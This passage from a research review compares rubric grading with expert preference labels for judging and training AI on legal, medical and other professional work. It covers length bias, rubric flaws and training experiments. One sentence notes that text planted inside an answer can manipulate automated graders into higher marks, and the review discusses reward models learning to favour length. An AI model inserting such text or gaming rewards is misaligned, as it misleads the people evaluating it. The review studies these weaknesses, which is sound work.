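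Spearman's correlation widens the gap further because it is coarse with only three levels. Swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.5, even though the other two pairs are in the right order. An average of 0.150 can come from a mix of tasks ranked perfectly and tasks ranked in nearly reverse order.

A pooled correlation therefore depends heavily on the number of judges. Even if each lawyer favoured the higher level only 55% of the time, pooling the judgements of about 217 lawyers would reach the same 93%, and the correlation would approach 1 with enough lawyers. Yang and colleagues also make this point, and recommend the win rate as the more direct measure of a single judgement. The win rate is therefore more useful to a developer who buys one label per pair, while the correlation suits a benchmark that collects many opinions on every task.

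Adding more judges doesn't help rubric grading in the same way. Averaging removes the lawyers' individual errors and leaves the ranking that the rubric implies. If the rubric gives more points to the weaker output, that output will rank higher no matter how many lawyers apply the rubric correctly.

### The longer output

The higher-level output was almost always the longer one. Excellent outputs were typically 1.38 times as long as good ones and twice as long as intermediate ones. A grader that always chose the text with more words would have a win rate of 0.993, far above the lawyers and all eight automated graders. A high win rate could therefore come from good legal judgement or from favouring longer answers.

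Some of the extra length probably reflects real quality. The prompt defined completeness as covering all relevant points and analytical depth as examining implications, and both are hard to do without writing more. But the lawyers also had a reason to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. The reported ratios and word-count gaps suggest outputs of very roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words, which would take about 18 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Three comparisons at the median speed take less than six minutes, so many lawyers must have skimmed.

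Two patterns in the original data are evidence against the lawyers simply choosing the longer text. Their win rate hardly changed with the difference in length, from 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The win rate was also higher in the slower half of the comparisons than in the faster half (70.8% against 64.9%), though one would expect hurried judges to rely more on length. Neither pattern rules out that the lawyers gave the longer text some credit regardless of how much longer it was.

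Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. Twelve of the original lawyers came back and judged 300 pairs similar to ones they had judged before. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to a target of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

words, where $w_E$ and $w_B$ are the original lengths of the excellent output and the weaker one. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate output would have about 3,000. The difference in length stays the same but now favours the weaker level.

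The lawyers preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs before the reversal and 43.7% after it. The drop was larger when the excellent output was paired with an intermediate one (from 74.4% to 42.8%) than with a good one (from 64.2% to 45.0%).

To estimate how much of the original advantage goes with length, Yang and colleagues assume that it has two parts. One part, $L$, depends on which output is longer and changes sign when the lengths are reversed. The other, $Q$, stays the same:

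$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

$L$ is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points. $Q$ is the average of the two rates, 57.0%, minus the 50% expected by chance, or 7.0 points. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

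This doesn't prove that lawyers are biased towards length, because the model assumes that rewriting changed only the length. The longer intermediate outputs may contain more useful analysis, in which case lawyers were right to prefer them. But if there were no length bias at all, an instruction to write more words must have turned outputs that lost to the excellent ones by 20 points into outputs that beat them by 6, which seems unlikely. If Claude instead filled the extra space with padding that made the outputs worse, the true length effect is larger than 13.3 points.

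The reversal tested only comparison, so we don't know how rubric scores would have changed. A longer output has more chances to meet a criterion but also more chances to earn a deduction. The model's estimate of the lawyers' win rate with lengths balanced is 57.0%, only 2.8 points above the win rate for rubrics. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the rubric figure covers all the pairs and isn't corrected for length, but they suggest that length may account for much of the lawyers' advantage from comparing.

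Another way to look for such effects is to measure the style of the answers. Salinas (2026) tested how much of the pattern in law professors' preferences could be explained by features such as length, organisation and confidence of tone. Yang and colleagues used word counts, readability measures and the number of headings and list items. A statistical model using only these features predicted choices on unseen tasks with an AUC of 0.67 for lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini, whose choices the features predict best, also agrees with the lawyers more than GPT-5.4 does. Some of that agreement may arise because both the lawyers and the smaller model tend to choose answers with the same surface features.

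### What went wrong with the rubrics

The lawyers' rubric scores were spread over the full range, so the rubrics did not fail simply because every output scored near the top. But about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, and the rest did little to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so the better output led in only 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The figure for good versus intermediate outputs was 53%.

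The content of the rubrics may explain part of this. Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. Such rubrics offer few points for judgement or nuance. The tasks also date from 2024, and the rubrics may require things that a 2026 model includes even when told to write an intermediate answer. *SoK* objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. All the rubrics came from one company, and Yang and colleagues accept that others might have done better.

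GPT-5.4 had a more specific problem with deductions. Its average scores were:

| Output | Points earned | Points deducted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The points earned rise with the level, as intended, but deductions rise faster at the top level, so the excellent outputs rank last. The scoring rules make this likely. A positive criterion adds points only once, however often the output satisfies it, while GPT-5.4 had to deduct points for every occurrence of a fault, and longer texts have more room for faults. Excellent outputs lost about 1.6 times as many points as intermediate ones but were twice as long, so they lost fewer points per word.

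Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled rubric scores rank excellent work above intermediate work on 83% of tasks, up from 37%, and above good work on 57%, up from 23%. Averaged over all three pairs of levels, the share of tasks ranked correctly rises from 37% to 71%. GPT-5.4's own comparisons also reach 71%, so on this measure they have no advantage over a rubric without deductions.

This experiment doesn't establish that rubrics should have no penalties. Removing penalties favours longer outputs, and in this experiment any change that favours longer outputs looks like an improvement. An invented citation can harm a client even if the memo has few errors per page. Penalties also explain little of the lawyers' low average. Removing them raised it from 57% to 60%, still far below the 91% the lawyers reached by comparing outputs.

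Rubric grading did worse on transactional work than on litigation. GPT-5.4's rubric scores had a win rate of 0.508 on litigation, which is about chance, and 0.357 on transactional work. The drop was smaller for lawyers using the rubrics, from 0.570 to 0.518. When lawyers compared outputs instead, their win rate was almost the same for both types of work.

### Mixed quality

Raising all six qualities together makes the better output better in every respect, at least in principle. Real work is usually more uneven. For example, a thorough memo may be vague about the contract's wording, or a precise one may miss a risk. *SoK* raises this as an objection to the whole design.

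Yang and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with mixed profiles, in which an output might be excellent in precision but intermediate in nuance. They counted intermediate as 1, good as 2 and excellent as 3, and had Claude write outputs for every combination of levels across the six qualities that averaged 1.5 or 2.5. GPT-5.4 then judged 1,500 pairs by both methods. The win rate was 0.58 for comparison and 0.45 for rubrics. This advantage of 0.13 was 0.03 smaller than the one for neighbouring levels in the main experiment, with a confidence interval from 0.09 smaller to 0.03 larger.

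So the advantage holds in at least this test of outputs with uneven quality, though no lawyers took part. The test also gives all six qualities equal weight. A lawyer who needs precise contract language could sensibly choose an output with a lower average, but that choice would count as a mistake in the win rate. The mixed profiles also don't reproduce the most important case in the two-memo example, where one memo covers a decisive issue and the other omits it.

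### The most senior lawyers

If comparison draws on knowledge that experienced lawyers can't easily put into words, it should help the most experienced lawyers most. Yang and colleagues report that comparison's advantage over the rubric was more consistent among highly experienced lawyers. But its advantage in win rate was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years in practice, at 0.050 compared with 0.127 for all lawyers. The win rate for this most experienced group was 0.557 when comparing and 0.506 with the rubric. The advantage was largest among lawyers with four to seven years of experience, whose win rates were 0.743 when comparing and 0.555 with the rubric.

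The most senior group had only seven lawyers, who made roughly 240 comparisons, so one or two people with unusual tastes could have produced much of the difference. If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Senior lawyers may have compared the outputs less carefully, or they may have been less impressed by long memos, perhaps because partners have to read so many. In the second case, their lower win rate would reflect better judgement. Breaking down the length reversal results by seniority would help to tell these explanations apart, but only twelve lawyers took that test, so the groups would be very small.

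### No training run

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgement, so the experiment can't show which would produce better legal work. Their data do show a risk in training on the lawyers' choices. The longer output was nearly always the one from the higher level, and lawyers preferred it about two-thirds of the time. A reward model fitted to those 1,530 choices could predict them fairly well by rewarding length alone, and the policy would then learn to write longer memos. Adding the 300 length-reversed pairs to the training data would make length less predictive, because the lawyers chose the longer text in only 56% of them.

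## Error analyses of automated graders and expert labellers

Agreement rates show how often two judges differ. To find out why, researchers ask both judges for their reasons, or plant errors and check which judge notices them. They have studied automated graders and professionals in these ways, but rarely on the same material.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

For an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 questions from their own field, with one answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. They also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate, and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same. Neither the experts nor GPT-4 used a rubric, so the differences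 between their choices come from the judge rather than the form of judgement.

| Which answer is better on ... | GPT-4's agreement with dietitians | GPT-4's agreement with psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 64% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% |
| Educational value | 55% | 60% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% |

On overall quality, dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's agreement exceeded chance by roughly half as much as the experts' did. The figures in the narrower rows are much less reliable because each row covers only about ten pairs, so one pair moves a figure by about ten points. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised overall agreement by four points in both fields, which is probably a difference of one question out of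 25.

The explanations are more informative than the percentages. The professionals objected to advice that could hurt someone. One dietitian rejected an answer for not stressing the dangers of a ketogenic diet for a person with diabetes, and a psychologist rejected another for suggesting a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 mostly repeated details from the answers and did not mention these problems. It also tended to call the more detailed answer clearer, whereas the professionals preferred short answers that a client could follow.

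GPT-4 wrote each explanation after it had chosen, so the explanation may not describe what produced the choice. The model is several generations old, so the agreement rates are weak evidence of how current graders perform.

### Who thinks of the dangers

A rubric could prevent some of these errors if its author thinks to name the dangers in advance. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared possible rubric authors in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024; final version 2026). Five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten people who had used such professionals' services and five models wrote criteria for three tasks in each field they covered. They wrote some criteria from the task alone, then revised or added to them after reading three AI answers.

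The dietitians wrote criteria using knowledge that the task didn't contain. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. For the same task, a model wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of added sugars, which almost any answer that discusses sugar at length would meet.

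The gap widened after the dietitians and models had read the answers. Before reading them, both groups wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety. Afterwards, the dietitians averaged 2.0 and the models 0.2. When one answer about weight loss recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both, but the models did not flag the problem. The models' later criteria mostly described things the answers already contained, so a rubric made this way could reward an error because an answer included it. In one case a model's criterion called for answers to explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

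These were older models with a short, plain prompt. Better instructions or an expert's reference answer might help. *SoK* reports that model-generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, but the models in those comparisons had no reference answer.

### The Polish appeal-board exam

An automated grader can miss things that experts would notice, even when its rubric comes from the right experts. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, sit an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam. The official committee marked the models' judgments by its usual standards. GPT-4o marked the same texts using criteria from the committee's documents, and was also given the correct legal analysis.

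| Judgment written by | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | +51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | +77 |

To pass, a candidate needs 50 points and no cardinal errors. A cardinal error is serious enough to fail the judgment on its own. The committee found cardinal errors in all three.

GPT-4o's marks were on average 63 points higher than the committee's. The use of legal provisions accounts for 28 of those points, because the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 on that criterion and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. The judgments cited articles that do not exist and applied real ones to the wrong issue. The analysis of the facts accounts for another 21 points. On language, GPT-4o and the committee differed by only one point out of ten for the two larger models.

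Correcting for leniency wouldn't solve the problem. Subtracting 63 points from each of GPT-4o's marks gives 25, 27 and 22, which still ranks the best two judgments in the wrong order and barely separates them from one that the committee found close to worthless.

Three texts and one older grader provide little evidence for a general failure rate. The criteria were also broad, worth up to 30 points each, and a list of specific yes-or-no items might have worked better. *SoK* takes the exam as evidence that a rubric doesn't catch every fundamental error, and suggests listing in advance the errors that fail an answer outright. Nobody has tested whether such a list would have caught these errors, and examiners disagree about what belongs on it.

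*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compares human annotators with model judges on open-ended exam answers. The annotators tended to reject an answer with an important error anywhere in it, even in a part the question didn't require. The model judges tended to accept it if it contained the expected information. The annotators were also stricter about misspelt medical terms, which they often took as a sign that the writer didn't know the terminology well. The annotators did not all apply the same standard, so some of the gap between them and the model judges depends on who was annotating.

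### Scales, comparisons and missing information

Some disagreement comes from the scale a grader has to use. *SoK* finds that models and humans agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on partial credit or finer scales. This is partly because different scores on a fine scale can become the same score on a coarse one. If a professor gives an argument 6 out of 10 and a model gives it 8, both may still mark it "met" on a yes-or-no criterion. Agreement is then higher, but the grader is no better. A developer who needs to separate good work from very good work may still want the finer scale.

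Comparing answers does not always improve automated grading. In a study of four US law-school finals with 205 student answers, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used a compressed version of their rubrics. Scoring each rubric element separately did not improve the results, and neither did using the rubric to compare answers in pairs. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, all eight models did better when they compared answers instead of using a rubric. One possible explanation is that each law professor's rubric already contained most of what that professor rewarded, which left little for comparisons to add.

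Some of GPT-5's errors in grading German law exams seem to have come from lacking information about what the examiner expected. Giving it the grading scheme and a sample solution raised its weighted kappa with the human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, so a team can't assume the improvement will carry over to the next model.

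Automated graders also have a weakness unrelated to professional knowledge: text inside an answer can manipulate them into giving it a higher mark.

### Fluency and format

Karp and colleagues report that the Polish committee itself at first thought the models' judgments were legally valid, and only on closer reading found that the reasoning was often unfounded. An expert who labels answers quickly may never read them that closely.

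Human markers respond to things other than substance. *SoK* reports that law grades rise with an answer's length, its legal jargon and the legibility of its handwriting, and that graders move towards a grade they have already seen. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment who preferred longer memos fit this pattern.

Doctors' choices are also somewhat related to an answer's length and formatting. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models and pick the better answer. They collected 1,571 preferences from 357 users. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for rejected ones. In a statistical model with several style features, length no longer predicted the choice, but bold text and lists did. Adjusting for style changed the ranking of the 12 models only slightly, and the ratings before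 and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.96.

Clinicians explained only 153 of their choices. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. This doesn't establish that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy, because detail is a sensible way to choose between two accurate answers, and Wu and colleagues' figures don't show how often clinicians chose a wrong answer.

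Citations have a more clearly measurable effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a model's advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time when it didn't. But citations also lowered physicians' resistance to incorrect advice from 92% to 35%. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways, and the physicians were making decisions rather than labelling pairs. Still, a labeller who trusts a citation without opening it would make the same mistake of accepting incorrect advice.

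### Errors that take checking

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a planted factual error or potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error adequately, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

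Judging by these figures, adding labellers would probably reduce missed errors only slowly. If each physician independently misses an error 70% of the time, all three members of a panel miss it 34% of the time, and in another 44% of cases only one notices it and is outvoted. A physician comparing two answers might do better than one checking a single draft, because a difference between the answers can draw attention to the error. The comparison wouldn't help if both answers contained the same error.

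Omissions are probably the hardest errors to detect. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, points out that a clinician can see a wrong statement on the page but has to recognise what is absent. The review also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Experts can therefore find many errors when that is their task, but a labeller can choose the better of two responses without checking any particular fact.

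Experts make more errors when they rush. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a benchmark of very hard questions, where the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading according to published literature. Expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully check its answer's accuracy. These questions had fixed answers, which should be easier to check than a long memo.

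Programmers have an advantage over doctors and lawyers as judges because they can run the code. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), users tried programs from two models and chose between them. Two experienced programmers then ran the code from 470 of these sessions, and their choices matched the users' 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Most disagreements involved two working programs that handled inputs or error messages differently. Across 31 models, *SWE-IF* (2025) finds that correctness and instruction following together predict human preference much better than either does alone, so programmers' preferences reflect more than correctness. Neither study counts how often programmers prefer broken code that looks good.

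### Judging outside one's specialty

A developer who can't find enough cardiologists may ask a general practitioner to judge cardiology answers. The closest evidence on how this affects the labels comes from people with no professional training. In a 2024 study by Szymanski and colleagues, ten lay users per field chose between the same answers as the experts. The lay users agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune models mostly on lay people's preferences.

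The difference is about nine questions out of 50, which is not much data. Doctors outside their specialty also know far more than lay people, and Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable difference between specialties in how often physicians disagreed. But if doctors outside their specialty do judge more like lay people, their labels will agree better with an automated grader, and a developer could mistake that higher agreement for evidence that the grader is good.

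### Mistakes in expert-written rubrics

Experts have more time to think when they write rubrics, but they still make mistakes. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts blindly compared expert-written and generated rubrics for 45 finance questions. Three of the expert rubrics contained an error. Two analysts pointed out two of these errors and preferred the generated rubric both times. The third judged both pairs on their weighting, did not mention the wrong values, and chose the flawed expert rubric once. Akyürek and colleagues found disputed criteria in *PRBench* more often than this, but some of those disputes may be differences of opinion.

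A wrong criterion in a rubric affects every answer that a grader marks with it, whereas a labeller's slip affects only one pair of answers. A standard agreement test doesn't detect wrong or missing criteria.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, used five models to look for flaws in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional. By majority vote, the models flagged 55.9% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and found a missing criterion in 89.1% of conversations. These rates deserve little trust because the models barely agreed on which criteria were flawed, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30, and no clinician checked their judgements.

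Dixit and Hosseini's separate experiment on bundled criteria is more convincing. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if each sign were a separate 2-point criterion. A criterion that requires all three signs has the opposite problem, because an answer with two gets nothing instead of 4 points. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria and had the same graders mark the same answers again. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that contained them, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same. The original scoring may have been right, though, since a physician may have meant that one warning sign is enough.

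Missing criteria are difficult to spot by reading the rubric alone. *RubricCraft* (2026) illustrates this with an invented task of adding a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leaving the other sheets unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are correct and that no other sheet has changed. An answer that enters the correct totals as fixed numbers instead of formulas would meet all three criteria, but its totals won't update when the sales figures change. Experts are more likely to find such gaps if they try a draft rubric on several different answers.

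### Which method misses which error

The table below matches each kind of error with the method more likely to miss it. "Same answers" refers to two studies in which professionals and models judged the same answers, though the professionals marked or accepted answers instead of choosing between pairs. "One side" means that the study measured a weakness of one method, and the comparison with the other is inferred. "Argument alone" means that the match is based on reasoning, without direct measurement.

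| Error | Method more likely to miss it | Study | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal legal error in a fluent text | Automated rubric grading | Karp and colleagues | Same answers |
| Important error next to the expected content | Automated rubric grading | *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* | Same answers |
| Dangerous advice that a model-written rubric doesn't mention | Automated rubric grading | Szymanski and colleagues, study of criteria | One side |
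| Failure to meet a need that the rubric's author overlooked | Automated rubric grading | *RubricCraft* | **Argument alone** |
| Answer that repeats a mistake in the rubric | Automated rubric grading | *FinAutoRubric* | One side |
| Factual error that takes checking | Expert preference labels | Epocrates | One side |
| Wrong advice with a citation | Expert preference labels | *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | One side |
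| Omission of something the rubric lists | Expert preference labels | *For the record* | One side |
| Weak content with good formatting | Expert preference labels | Wu and colleagues | **Argument alone** |
| Specialist error judged by a non-specialist | Expert preference labels | Szymanski and colleagues, study of GPT-4 | **Argument alone** |

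## Training experiments with rubric and preference rewards

A grader's errors matter in training if they change which answers the model learns to write. Several teams have trained models on rubric scores and reported large gains. Such an experiment can help a developer choose between rubrics and expert preference labels only if it also trains a second model on experts' choices, and if professionals, or at least something other than another rubric grader, judge the results. So far no published experiment seems to meet both conditions.

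Most of these experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm turns each answer's reward $R_j$ into

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 becomes more likely if the group averages 0.5, but less likely if the group averages 0.7. Although a rubric scores one answer at a time, GRPO uses the scores only to compare answers to the same prompt, much as a preference label does. A rubric is useful for this kind of training if it ranks the policy's own answers as a professional would.

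### Rubrics against ratings

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and separately on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, both from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen's answers. In the best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10. Training on this mark beat training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

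Grading against a reference answer was a much stronger alternative to rubrics than a plain rating was. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which let them also use rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
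| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but a reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of them, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving the grader expert information in any form.

Gunjal and colleagues did not test rubric rewards against a reward model trained on preferences. They argue that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length, but they did not train one. HealthBench also favours rubric rewards, because it is itself a rubric benchmark and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have known answers, and the relative gain there was much smaller.

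The rubrics were not always sensible. One science prompt is about how "immulcifiers" (presumably "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric lists an explanation of immulcifiers as an important criterion. The policy could therefore earn credit for confidently explaining a word that a chemist would probably have queried.

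Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether a rubric helps a grader recognise the better of two answers. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts, each with a clinician-approved answer, and had the model o3 make each answer worse, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People screened the altered answers to confirm they were worse. Grader models of several sizes then rated both versions from 1 to 10. Every grader gave the approved answer the higher rating more often with a rubric than without one, and the smaller graders improved most.

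In this test, the "preferred" answer is the one that was not deliberately damaged; no expert chose between the two. Rubrics written from a reference answer may have had a further advantage, because if the reference was the approved answer itself, the rubric would list some of the things that o3 removed. Rubrics written without a reference answer also beat plain ratings, though by less, and this is the cleaner result. It supports giving graders criteria, but predicting which of two plausible answers a physician would choose is harder.

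### The grader matters as much as the rubric

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the training with the same rubrics, another small model (Qwen3-4B-Base) and five different graders. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending only on the grader. The model gained less than half as much with the least effective grader as with the best.

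This spread of 4.3 points is about as large as the 4.2 points that a rubric added to a reference answer in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and test sets, so the match is approximate. Still, a team that compared a rubric reward using one grader model with a preference reward built on another could easily mistake the effect of the model for that of the method.

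GPT-4o-mini graded the test in this experiment too, but training with it gave no obvious advantage. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.296, while the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.317. Simply averaging the marks of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't help either. The resulting policy scored 0.307, below the policy trained with the best single grader. When Liu and colleagues ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which these two graders disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

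### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct experimental comparison of rubrics and preferences. It uses two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, in the same way as the checklists.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the checklists. It read an instruction and answers from four smaller models of varying ability, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The policy wrote two answers to each of 130,000 instructions. The larger model scored each answer 25 times on every item, and its scores were averaged. Where a short program could check an item, such as how often a letter appears, the program's result also counted. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labelled the higher-scoring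 answer as chosen, and trained the policy by direct preference optimisation. For the reward models, they kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward.

On IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check, the checklists raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to about 76. On InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklists and to 83.5 with the better reward model. Checklists were the only reward that improved scores on all five benchmarks. But the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the paper's title overstates the result even for everyday tasks.

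Training on the same large model's ratings without a checklist lowered scores on both IFEval and InFoBench, so the model's ability as a grader can't explain the improvement. The checklist must have helped, perhaps by making the grader look at every requirement.

These results may not carry over to specialist work, because an instruction such as "write three paragraphs and mention the price" already contains most of the criteria for grading the response. In the two-memo example, the client asks only whether it may terminate. The contract specifies registered post, and the lawyer needs the expertise to check how the notice was sent without being asked. The reward models were also trained on general preferences, so one trained on lawyers' choices might do better or worse than Skywork on legal tasks.

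Other comparisons are also limited to general-purpose data. *Open Rubric System* reports that its rubric-based comparisons match human preferences better than strong reward models do on standard general-purpose tests. *C2* (2026) trains both kinds of grader from the same 5,000 general preference pairs. One learns from the pairs alone, and the other also learns from rubrics that help or mislead it about those pairs. An 8-billion-parameter grader of the second kind averaged 78.5% accuracy, as good as a grader that received rubrics from a model four times as large. However, the rubrics also gave it nearly three times as many training examples as the grader trained on pairs alone.

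### Both signals from the same experts

A direct test would have one group of experts compare answers and write rubrics for the same tasks, train one policy on the comparisons and another on the rubrics, and ask other experts to judge the results. A search of preprints found no such study. Yang and colleagues attribute this to earlier datasets, which did not contain both kinds of annotation from the same pool of experts. Their own legal dataset does, but it has only 30 tasks, which is very few for training a policy and would be more suitable for a pilot.

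In medicine, Lyu, Wang and colleagues came close in *ClinAlign* (2026). They collected 7,034 medical questions with paired answers from public chatbot comparisons and had three physicians choose the better answer in each pair. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs. Their choices matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, which is a good reason not to substitute general preferences for expert ones.

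GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items from each question, its two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The process cost about $15,200, or $2.16 per rubric, compared with the roughly $177 per task that Chen and colleagues paid for legal rubrics.

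The price was low partly because the physicians were paid $24 an hour and partly because they worked quickly, spending 632 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per question. Those 5.4 minutes included at least two physicians' reading of the rubric and possibly the three preference labels. A physician with only a minute or two can notice a wrong rubric item, but probably doesn't have time to think of a missing one.

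Training on these data raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 5.2% to 22.9% on HealthBench-Hard, a subset of difficult HealthBench conversations. The only comparison is with the same model before this training, so the result doesn't separate the value of the rubrics from that of the physicians' choices behind them. The missing experiment would add a third model trained on those choices alone and replace the HealthBench grader with a panel of physicians, at modest cost.

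### Should an expert write the rubric?

A rubric reward needs thousands of rubrics, so developers would like models to write them. Yang and colleagues note that much of this research assumes a rubric written from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. Gunjal and colleagues' results fit that assumption, with scores of 35.9% for model-written rubrics and 34.8% for physician-written ones. But the model-written rubrics relied on expert answers, and the score was 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without those answers.

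In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), training with human-written rubrics produced a better policy than training with o3-mini's rubrics on seven of nine measures. On held-out tasks in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, the policy trained with human-written rubrics scored 39.2%, against 37.1% for the one trained with o3-mini's. Those tasks were also graded with human-written rubrics, which gives an advantage to training rubrics in the same style. On GPQA-Diamond, where rubric style doesn't matter, the policy trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored slightly higher, at 36.6% against 36.2%.

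Models that see only the question write noticeably worse rubrics than people do. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 difficult pairs of answers with expert-annotated rubrics in *RubricBench*, and found a substantial gap between these rubrics and those of even the best models. The experts derived their criteria strictly from the instructions, so a lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain the gap. The models also seem to have trouble recognising which parts of a request matter.

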